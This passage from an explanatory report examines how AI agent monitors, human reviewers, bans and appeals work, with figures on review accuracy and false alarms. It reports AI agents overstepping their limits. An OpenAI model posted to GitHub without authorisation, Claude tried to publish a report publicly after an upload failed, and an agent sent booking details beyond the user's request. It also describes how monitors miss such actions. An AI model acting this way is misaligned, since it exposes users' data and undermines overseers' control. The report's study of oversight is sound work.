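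OpenAI then restored only limited access. By July 20 the model had been back in use for several weeks, and the company reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time. OpenAI decided when to pause, what counted as a repair and when to resume, and its account mentions no outside reviewer.

### When a hold interrupts half-finished work

Holding an agent partway through a job can do more damage than letting it finish or never letting it start. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. It has to copy the records, redirect the website to the new database and then delete the old copy. A monitor pauses it after the redirection, but some of the copied records are faulty. Customers now see wrong data, and the agent could fix it but has to wait for permission.

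Databases have a partial remedy called a transaction, a group of changes that take effect either all together or not at all. If a hold interrupts a transaction, the database can usually undo the unfinished changes. But an open transaction can block other users from the same records during the review. It also normally covers only one database, so it would not undo the change to the website.

Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of commands joined together as one action, so if the agent submits the whole change at once, the hold comes before the first step. If the agent submits the steps separately, auto mode could allow two and block the third. The agent, still running, could try to restore the old arrangement, but that might mean deleting the new copy, and auto mode is designed to block destructive commands. If the agent is running headless and reaches the limit on denials, the process ends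 with the work half done.

A reviewer in this situation needs more choices than "resume" and "stop". They may need to let the agent finish one step or undo one, which requires knowing the state of the database as well as why the monitor raised the flag. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. Reviewing the full plan before the first step would also avoid interrupting the agent partway through.

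### When the user lifts every hold

A hold that the user can lift is only as good as the user's judgment. In the Anthropic study in which auto mode blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, 1,053 paid testers each saw one of those commands as a permission prompt, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results are better evidence of carelessness than the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, which does not show carelessness by itself because most commands are probably safe.

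Suppose a monitor catches 83% of harmful actions, as auto mode did with real overeager actions, and asks the user about each one. If users refuse only 13.6% of the actions it catches, the monitor and the user together stop about 11% of harmful actions. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a monitor like OpenAI's, since a rare alert about a specific problem should get more attention than one of many routine prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. Users reject 39% of plans when Claude presents a whole plan for approval, although people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

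Anthropic's auto mode never approves certain actions, such as sending code or secrets outside, even if the user asks for them. The user can't approve them at a prompt either, and has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This makes it harder to allow the action by reflex, but a determined user can still do it. Organisations can add similar rules.

Letting the user lift a hold makes most sense in cases like the branch deletion, where the user knows what they authorised and would suffer the loss. If an agent is about to break into a stranger's system, the user may know what they authorised but has less reason to be careful, because someone else would be harmed. If the user is the suspect, letting them lift the hold defeats its purpose, which is why a suspended ChatGPT user can't get back in by acknowledging the warning.

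### When the data has already left

OpenAI quickly closed its model's unauthorised post on GitHub, but several people in the same public contest had already seen the method and used it. The contest was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Six later record submissions cited the post, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 during an evaluation by another company, Prime Intellect.

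The leak did little obvious harm, since it made a useful training method public. If the post had contained customers' medical records, closing it would not have got them back either. A review that begins after data has left can still prevent a second leak. It can sometimes also make the stolen material useless, for example when the company replaces a leaked password, but a medical history can't be replaced.

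This favours checking actions before they take effect when the effect is hard to undo. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied the command and asked the user what to do next. A monitor that read the session an hour later might have caught the mistake just as reliably, but only after the report was public.

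### Holding first and reviewing later

The usual argument for holding first depends on four premises:

1. The harm would be much worse than a delay, or impossible to undo.
2. The hold acts early enough to prevent it.
3. Lifting the hold puts a wrongly stopped user or agent back roughly where they were.
4. A review follows soon, and the reviewer really can lift the hold.

If all four are true, a company can reasonably stop many harmless sessions to catch a few harmful ones. OpenAI's image check is a good example. An innocent user loses one picture until a moderator looks at it, but an abusive image, once released, could spread too far to be recalled.

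The fourth premise is often the weakest, because the cost of a false hold grows while it lasts. Suppose each hour of delay costs d, the review takes t hours and the harm, which the hold would prevent, would cost H. The cost rule for thresholds, with dt as the cost of a false alarm and H as the cost of a miss, then favours holding when

p > dt ÷ (dt + H)

If each hour of delay does 10 units of damage and the harm would do 10,000, a hold that lasts six minutes is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above about 0.01%. That threshold rises to about 1% if the review takes ten hours, and to about 7% if the session waits 72 hours over a long weekend. So a company that can't staff weekend reviews should hold fewer sessions then, or make the holds less damaging.

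The third premise fails when the delay does permanent damage. A security team might use a model to trace an intruder who is copying files from its network. The team's questions about break-in methods would look much like an attacker's. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards in its programming interface may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work, and that it may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews the activity. If the review clears the team an hour after the intruder has finished, the team regains access too late to stop the copying. When the loss from a wrong hold is as large as the harm from a wrong release, the formula gives a threshold of 50%, and caution is no longer a reason to prefer the hold.

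Providers can avoid this delay by reviewing users before an emergency. OpenAI has an invitation-only programme through which security researchers and teams can seek access to more capable or permissive models for defensive work, subject to the same usage policies. But advance approval only helps people who knew they would need it, and a small company under attack for the first time is unlikely to have applied. Routing a request to a weaker model also helps, because the team keeps some assistance while it waits.

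## How flagged sessions are reviewed

In a review, a person or a model decides how to respond to a flag. In the branch case, the user could read the delete command and refuse it, a second model could compare the command with the request, or an employee could read the whole session the next day.

The user knows what they meant by "old branches", but usually sees one command at a time and wants to get on with the job. A second model can check every flag within seconds, but has to infer the user's wishes from the transcript. Trained staff can study the surrounding conversation and consult colleagues, but can handle only a small share of cases.

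Companies mostly use the first two kinds of review for agents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined commercial agents and found that the only alternative to asking the user was often a model reviewer, which users might have little or no control over. Decisions about people's accounts more often go to staff.

### How OpenAI's staff review accounts

OpenAI describes this sequence for ChatGPT accounts that may involve violence:

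1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.
2. Trained staff read the flagged exchange in context.
3. They dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.
4. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and rates the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and some cases go to the police.

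A ban can extend to the person's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop them from opening new ones.

The second step matters most for someone like the user who describes violent scenes over several days. A classifier might flag a single description of a building, but a reviewer could notice that the scenes had moved from the characters' feelings to a real building's opening hours, or that they were from a novel.

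OpenAI's account doesn't include figures on how many flags the staff dismiss or how often two reviewers would agree. The evidence on how well people review comes from experiments, mostly on other kinds of review.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In the Anthropic study, testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. The study also shows how often the two made the same mistakes. Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

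Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed 6 that people refused. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to auto mode would have stopped only 6 more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands auto mode allowed. The commands that got past auto mode were apparently harder for people to recognise too, which makes people less useful as a second check.

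The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session, which is consistent with approval fatigue, the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. But fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved the dangerous command, because about five in six did so even early on. The fall might also be partly due to differences between testers, if those who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

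If a reviewer's attention does run out, asking them to review more often can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires and found that the safest policy was to ask about fewer actions than possible. The result comes from a model applied to scored data, so it shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure it in people.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may also have read less carefully than a programmer protecting a live database. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection.

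More importantly, the testers were approving routine prompts and had no particular reason to suspect the one that mattered. An investigator who opens a flagged session already knows that something may be wrong. The 13.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often OpenAI's staff would recognise a dangerous conversation.

Even for on-the-spot approval, the rate depends heavily on the setting. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, including 7 that went beyond its task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

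That is over four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but Yan's participants had an easier job. They saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which were overreach, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. They were also selective, as about 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

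In another group, a model allowed 8 of the actions by itself and sent the other 10, including all the overreach, to the participant. This group did no better, blocking 53.9% of the overreach. Having a model remove harmless prompts may therefore not be enough to make people careful, but the cut from 18 prompts to 10 was modest, and the remaining prompts described the actions in the same words as before.

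### What makes people look closely

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Some of this gap is unrelated to safety, but plans also give people more to judge.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user less than a plan or a preview of changes to a file. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which uses this example, analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt had failed to explain what the command would do. (Some reports fell into both groups.)

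Even a clear description of the command is sometimes not enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may lie outside the action. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether or not the agent has made a backup. A plan could show the backup and the deletion together.

An approval is also weak evidence that the user agrees. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool should not treat them as permission to do the same thing again. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without an approval prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

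A visible failure seems to make people look at an agent's work, at least briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the tests fail in two, and had a defect that the tests did not detect in two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

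The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that reviewers need to know the subject of the session, and that experience with agents doesn't replace that knowledge.

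Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group is very small, and the study found no overall benefit from having seen a visible failure earlier. Still, a flag, like a failed test, gives the reader a reason for doubt. If that doubt fades after one uneventful task, a reviewer may soon lose it in a queue where most flags are false.

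### How often trained reviewers agree

Two careful reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same session. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators independently marked 160 agent trajectories as safe or unsafe and agreed on 128 (80%). A GPT-5.4 judge gave the same answer as the annotators on 85% of those 128.

How often reviewers agree depends on what they are judging. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people who rated the same trajectories from 0 to 3 gave identical scores 91.5% of the time for the risk of the agent's tool calls, but only 49.6% of the time for the agent's helpfulness. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students with a background in agent safety matched the benchmark's final labels about 85% of the time on where the risk came from and what harm it caused, but only 67% of the time on how the agent had gone wrong. Reviewers may therefore agree that a session was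 dangerous but disagree about what the company should fix.

High agreement can also be misleading when harmful cases are rare. Suppose two reviewers each pick 2% of sessions at random and call them harmful. They will agree on 0.98² + 0.02², or about 96%, without having read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compared a person's labels with those of an automatic detector that looked for agents checking their own work, and the kappa was only 0.29. The person found no checking in 75 of 81 traces, so a detector that always answered "no" would usually have agreed with them.

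Reviewers can agree on what an agent did but disagree about what the user's request covered. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an AI agent to send the dates of some shows to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human annotator thought this exceeded the request, while a model judge treated the extra details as context.

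In other disagreements, the person is wrong. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person reviewed 30 transcripts to check the model judges, without seeing their verdicts. The researchers attributed one disagreement to the person, who had ignored some file edits as unimportant although the written rule counted any edit.

Model reviewers can detect a danger but still allow the action on weak evidence of consent. This happened in most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, for example when the classifier treated one earlier approval as standing approval.

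Clinicians also review alerts as part of their work, and their judgments vary. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), two clinicians grading the same alert from a patient monitored at home chose the same level of urgency 59.7% of the time on average. When clinicians regraded some of their own cases, they matched their earlier answer 75.8% of the time. Agreement should be higher for a yes-or-no decision, since the clinicians had several levels to choose from. But if safety staff are similarly inconsistent, whether a user keeps an account could depend partly on who reads the case and when.

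### When the reviewer sees the monitor's verdict

A reviewer who knows what the monitor decided may defer to it. This is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. In an experiment the report cites, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

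For the human check in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, one of the paper's authors reviewed 90 traces with the automatic labels visible and confirmed all the labels for 67 of them in a single step. The paper acknowledges that this favours agreement with the automatic labels.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) tested reviewers of AI-generated video advertisements. Reviewers who saw the AI's findings on screen accepted 75% of those about products, but only 46% of the product findings matched labels that people had made without seeing the AI's findings. Some of this difference may be bias, but the AI may also have pointed out real problems that people had overlooked. One of the two reviewers who worked without the findings marked far fewer scenes than the other.

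People who know the work may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of this bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the answer. This suggests that trained safety staff should do better than hired testers if the queue leaves them time to think.

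A company could hide the monitor's score and reasons until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion. In a long agent session, the reviewer would still need to know where to look, so the company could show only the flag's location. Each review would take longer, but the reviewer's agreement with the monitor would be stronger evidence that the monitor was right.

### When harmful cases are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average.

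A majority vote did not help. If each reviewer finds a harmful case with probability p, and they decide independently, a majority of three finds it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If reviewers err independently and each catches less than half of the harmful cases, a majority vote of three catches fewer than one reviewer alone. With each reviewer catching 48.9%, the majority would catch about 48.4%. The miss rate also rose in the students' data as more people voted. Escalating a case when any one of the three finds it harmful would catch about 87% if their errors were independent, but it would also produce more false alarms. The real gain would be smaller because people who share a bias tend to miss the same cases.

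Epping and colleagues then tested a remedy with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. The researchers mixed in practice images with known answers and told participants after each one whether they had been right. Participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images when half of the practice images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did, but they also raised more false alarms.

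Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped when the researchers combined several people's answers. When 20% of the practice images showed cancerous cells, groups of nine missed about 28% of the cancerous cells if they answered yes or no. If they gave probabilities and the researchers corrected these statistically, the groups missed about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of around 3%.

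A safety team could try something similar by adding known harmful sessions to its queue and telling reviewers afterwards how they had done. This may be needed more in safety reviews, because if only 2% of flags are correct, harmful cases are much rarer than in either blood-cell study. A second model that removes most of the false flags would save time and might also keep reviewers more alert. But judging one image is very different from reading a long conversation, so the size of the effect could differ.

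### Working from a summary

Investigating a flag can mean reading a stranger's private conversations. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can access, has them work in secure systems and binds them to confidentiality. A company can further reduce what reviewers see by having a model summarise the flagged session, leaving out names and unrelated matters. The reviewer could use the summary to dismiss obvious false alarms and open the original only when real doubt remains.

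Summaries save time as well as protect privacy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of how users check a web-browsing agent's work. A list of every step overwhelmed people, while a summary of the overall process could hide mistakes in individual steps. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

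In one of these sessions, the agent's log listed three items as added to an online shopping cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant believed the log. A summary based on the agent's account would repeat this mistake, so a summary for reviewers should draw on the commands and their results.

Summaries of conversations often lose important wording. "The user asked for help describing an attack on an office building" could accurately summarize either a novelist's chat or an attacker's. It leaves out the character names that suggest fiction and the real street address that suggests a real attack. A summary of the booking case that said only "the agent sent the show dates" would omit the details that the two judges disagreed about.

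The model that raised the flag is also a poor choice to write the summary, because it may select passages that support the flag and omit those that would clear the user. Exact quotations from the flagged passages, with some surrounding text, would help the reviewer notice this. A reviewer should also read the original session before banning anyone, since the user can't point out what the summary omitted until after losing the account. Wrong dismissals are harder to discover, because users have no reason to complain when the company drops their case. To find them, someone would have to open a sample of the dismissed sessions and compare each with its summary, which would sacrifice some of the privacy that the summaries protect.

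## What false alarms cost and how they are corrected

A false alarm does almost no harm if a reviewer dismisses it within a minute, but it can do someone great harm if it ends in a ban or a police visit. How common false alarms seem depends on whether one looks at the false-positive rate or the share of flags that are wrong. The invented monitor that flagged 65 of 1,000 sessions had a false-positive rate of 5%, but about 75% of its flags were wrong.

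The false-positive rate matters to harmless users because it is the chance that the monitor will flag any given session of theirs. Reviewers mostly see flagged sessions, so they notice the share of flags that are wrong. A regulator needs both figures and the number of people affected. If each user has one session, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that a service with a million harmless users wrongly flags about 1,000 of them, and a service with a hundred million wrongly flags about 100,000.

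### Who bears the cost

A false alarm in Claude Code's auto mode usually leads only to a retry, but a wrongful ban is much worse. Banned users can log in to export their data, but Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation, so a novelist might not get every draft back. When Anthropic puts an organisation on hold, members whose own accounts are in good standing can also lose access.

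False alarms fall unevenly on users. People who study malware or dangerous viruses send requests that resemble an attacker's, so a monitor is likely to flag them far more often than someone planning a holiday. Suppose 1% of a service's harmless users do such work, and in a year the monitor wrongly flags 10% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. About half of all wrongly flagged users then belong to that 1%, which the overall false-positive rate of about 0.2% doesn't show.

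Reviewers lose time to false alarms, and a queue full of them makes real cases easier to miss. The user also loses some privacy when a reviewer opens the session. In its account of how it handles child sexual exploitation, OpenAI writes that its experts review material only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. This protects most users' privacy, but a false alarm can still lead a stranger to read a harmless conversation. If the reviewer dismisses the flag, the user may never find out that someone read it.

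In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had not reported the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account. It said it avoids over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). These harms are real, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in stressing them at the time.

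Canada's AI minister then told OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. In March, Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, warned that the company would wrongly flag more users as a result. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reports two precedents he gave: automatic reporting of child pornography had caught parents who photographed their child in the bath, and innocent people had struggled to get their names off no-fly lists. Leyton-Brown gave no figures for ChatGPT, but a lower threshold for reporting people would increase wrongful flags unless detection also improved.

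Because different people bear these costs, a company that counts only its own will choose the wrong threshold. Suppose a false alarm costs the company $10 in reviewer time and the user $200 in lost work, while a miss does $10,000 of damage. If the company counts all of these costs, it should flag a session when the probability of harm is above about 2%. If it ignores the user's loss, it will flag anything above about 0.1%, which is too many sessions. Much of the damage from a miss may fall on strangers, and a company that ignored that damage would flag too few.

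### OpenAI's claim of 48% fewer flags

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* introduced a classifier that looks for abuse material in images, including new images not in any database. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, in an evaluation on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. An image flagged by the classifier was also about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool.

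These two claims are consistent. Suppose the old tool flags 1,000 images, of which 100 show abuse. If the new one flags 520 and still finds about 100, precision rises from 10% to about 19%. The 10% is a made-up example, but precision would nearly double from any starting point.

UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* reported instead that the tool "falsely flags about 48% fewer images", but the 48% is the drop in the reviewers' workload. In the example, false flags fall by 53%, from 900 to 420. If half of the old tool's flags had been correct, false flags would fall by 96%, from 500 to 20. The chance that the tool flags a harmless image falls by at least 48%, but neither account gives that chance before or after the change.

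The 48% is also OpenAI's own estimate, which Kumari attributes to early internal evaluations, so it is not yet a measured saving in reviewers' time. Even if the two tools find "roughly the same number" of abusive images, they may find different ones, and they may not find most of them.

Early partners reported results that measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. At fal, which hosts AI models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is its precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The other flags may also have been correct, because a correct flag can lead to something milder than a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall for one kind of material.

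Outsiders previously had much less information. In April, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that no one could say how well child-safety algorithms work, and that organisations routinely gave up on such tools because they could not evaluate them. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), three of whom also co-wrote the April piece, welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish evaluation details as a rare move in the field. The model card that OpenAI (2026) released with the classifier has sections on demographic performance, known limitations and how to understand precision.

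### Accuracy figures in transparency reports

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires companies to report what the European Commission calls "the accuracy and rate of error" of their automated moderation. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can mislead when harm is rare. The invented monitor classified 947 of its 1,000 sessions correctly (94.7%), but a monitor that never flagged anything would have scored 98%. A single "rate of error" can also mislead because it could mean either of the two figures at the start of this section, or a mixture of false alarms and misses.

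OpenAI Ireland's report for 2025 covers activity by people in the EU on five services:

- ChatGPT
- ChatGPT Search
- GPTs, a catalogue of customised versions of ChatGPT
- the OpenAI Developer Forum
- Sora 1, a video generator

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* gives no error rate and refers readers to separate standardised tables for the authoritative data. According to the letter, OpenAI records a warning as a suspension in those tables, and if it takes two actions over one piece of content, it counts both. The number of suspensions can therefore be much higher than the number of people who lost access. The report does not list Codex or OpenAI's programming interface, so it is of little help in judging false alarms about coding agents.

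OpenAI's report for 2024 includes a section on accuracy and possible error but gives no error rate. OpenAI writes that trained staff typically identify the violations that lead to account termination through manual review, and that internal experts check their work. For the automated moderation of GPTs, it reports that a new model improved by 42% on the "area under precision recall curve" in an internal test. This measure summarises precision across all levels of recall, so the new model was better at separating harmful content from harmless content. The number of false alarms also depends on the threshold OpenAI chose and on how much of the content was harmful, so readers can't work it out from the 42%.

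Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is narrower, covering May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law. Its data are in separate tables rather than in the overview, and Anthropic notes that the tables' format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

Both companies also publish how many reports they send to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 15,079. These totals don't show how many reports were mistaken. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier for previously unknown material. A parent's new photo of a child in the bath is very unlikely to match the fingerprint of a known abuse image, so the mistake Leyton-Brown described is much more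 likely among the classifier's reports.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Bans rose nearly eightfold from the previous six months, and appeals grew about as fast.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3% |
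| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5% |

Anthropic published the 2024 figures in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and those for early 2025 in August. The 1.45 million figure comes from its January 2026 update. The users' campaign No AI Lockout quotes the number of appeals for the same half-year, along with 1,700 reversals.

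Anthropic reversed the ban in about 4% of appeals in the second half of 2024, 3% in the second half of 2025 and nearly 11% in the first half of 2026. The jump could mean that more bans were wrong, that Anthropic handled appeals better or that different people appealed. The 11.4 million bans include those for misuse, for breaching the terms of service and for using Claude from unsupported regions. If regional bans made up much of the increase in bans, the reversal rate might have risen because users can disprove a wrong location more easily than a suspicion about their intentions.

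The periods may not match exactly either. Some of the 42,000 reversals may concern bans from 2025, and some appeals from June were probably still undecided when the period ended.

### Why the reversal rate is not the false-positive rate

The false-positive rate for bans is the number of harmless accounts that Anthropic banned divided by the number of all harmless accounts. The published figures include neither number. Reversals amount to 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans, but neither percentage shows how many bans were wrong, because about 96% of bans led to no appeal and some innocent users who appeal will lose.

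Two invented companies show how little the reversal rate reveals. Each has a million accounts, of which 980,000 are harmless, and each bans 10,000.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bans | 2,000 | 100 |
| Appeals from wrongly banned users | 200 | 60 |
| Appeals from rightly banned users | 400 | 540 |
| Reversals, all of them wrong bans | 60 | 60 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 10% | 10% |
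| Share of bans that are wrong | 20% | 1% |
| False-positive rate | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Most of company A's wrongly banned users don't appeal. Only 60 of the 200 who do appeal get their accounts back, because a reviewer reads the same conversation that led to the ban and usually reaches the same conclusion. Company B accepts new evidence, and all 60 of its wrongly banned users who appeal succeed. At both companies, most appeals come from people who did break the rules, since appealing takes little effort. The two companies have identical reversal rates, though company A's bans are wrong 20 times as often.

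If company A also began to accept new evidence, it might reinstate 180 of its 200 innocent appellants. Its reversal rate would rise to 30%, even with no more wrong bans than before. A company could therefore lower its reversal rate by making its appeals process worse.

Reversals can still help a company find mistakes. If many successful appeals come from crime novelists, for example, the company knows which classifier to fix, even though it can't tell from the appeals how many novelists it has banned.

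### How the remedies compare

The easiest way to correct a false alarm is to let the user or agent try again. This works better for overreach than for misuse, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version gets through.

A warning before a ban protects users from occasional errors. OpenAI's 2024 report describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and may end access after repeated misuse. Suppose a classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an ordinary user in any month, and the company bans people after flags in three consecutive months. If the errors are independent, the chance of a ban in any given three months is one in a million. But a novelist whose chapters have a 50% chance of triggering the classifier each month has a 12.5% chance. Warnings do little for people whose legitimate work keeps setting off false alarms, unless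 they can contest each warning. Anthropic invites users to email if they think it warned them by mistake.

Warnings also help little with the most serious suspicions. OpenAI's 2024 report lists uploading child sexual abuse material among the violations serious enough for account termination. If a classifier flagged a parent's photo of their child in the bath, the parent would have to rely on the human moderator who checks the flag to catch the mistake.

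Specialists may benefit more from verified access, in which a company checks who someone is in advance and then applies looser rules to their requests. This makes sense because a request for help with malware is less likely to be malicious if it comes from a hospital's confirmed security team than if the same request comes from an anonymous account. OpenAI's invitation-only programme for security researchers works this way. OpenAI describes a similar exception for images in a letter on the website of US Senator Jeanne Shaheen. It says it checks all image uploads against fingerprints from Take It Down, a programme for removing sexual images of minors, unless a customer meets "stringent requirements" for an exemption.

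Providers can also use verification to decide who receives a sensitive tool. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations can use OpenAI's new image classifier only if they have a way to review flagged material and report it to the national centre. ROOST offers free software for both, so small organisations do not have to build their own.

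Verified access favours people with institutions behind them, because a student or freelance researcher may have nobody to vouch for them. A stolen verified account is also more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, so companies should keep logging what verified users do, even if they block less of it. Otherwise they may have to search for misuse long afterwards, as Anthropic did with its contractors' biology requests.

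Users also need to know why they lost access, and EU law requires platforms to tell them in many cases. Business Today reports that when OpenAI suspends users for requesting child abuse material, its emails give the reason, the length of the suspension and the steps available to them. A novelist would struggle to contest a notice that gives only "violent content" as the reason, but if it identified the passage, they could send the manuscript it came from. Identifying the passage would also show an attacker what to rephrase, so companies have some reason to be less specific when they suspect a serious attack.

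An appeal works best when a different person hears it. The clinicians in *From Days to Minutes* agreed with their own earlier grades more often than with a colleague's, which suggests that asking the same reviewer again is a weaker check. OpenAI's 2024 report says that a human reviews appeals against termination, and Anthropic's support page says that its Safeguards team can investigate further. Neither document guarantees a reviewer who had no part in the original decision. Even a new reviewer may repeat the mistake if they see only the same transcript, so the user should be able to add evidence.

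Appeals also have to be quick. Anthropic warns on its support page that replies are taking longer than normal. No AI Lockout complains that ordinary users have only "a form and silence", while a public post can sometimes make a company look again. If a ChatGPT suspension lasts 24 hours and the appeal takes two days, a successful appeal restores no access. It could still help the user later if OpenAI removes the mistaken violation from their history, because repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions or a permanent ban.

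## How much evidence each consequence requires

Whoever hears an appeal has to decide whether the evidence justified the ban, so a company needs an evidence standard, a rule for how strong the evidence must be before the company may impose a given consequence on a user. This standard is separate from the alert threshold, which determines which sessions get reviewed.

A 1% chance of serious harm can be reason enough to read a session, but a company that banned people on a 1% chance would be wrong about 99 times in 100. If a company lowers its threshold for review, its staff will read more sessions, but it should still require as much evidence as before to ban someone.

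### From a review to the police

The consequences increase in severity. OpenAI has published its wording for the most severe one, but the standards in this table are only one reasonable proposal, based on how much harm a mistake does.

| Consequence | What the evidence must show | Suggested standard | Harm if mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
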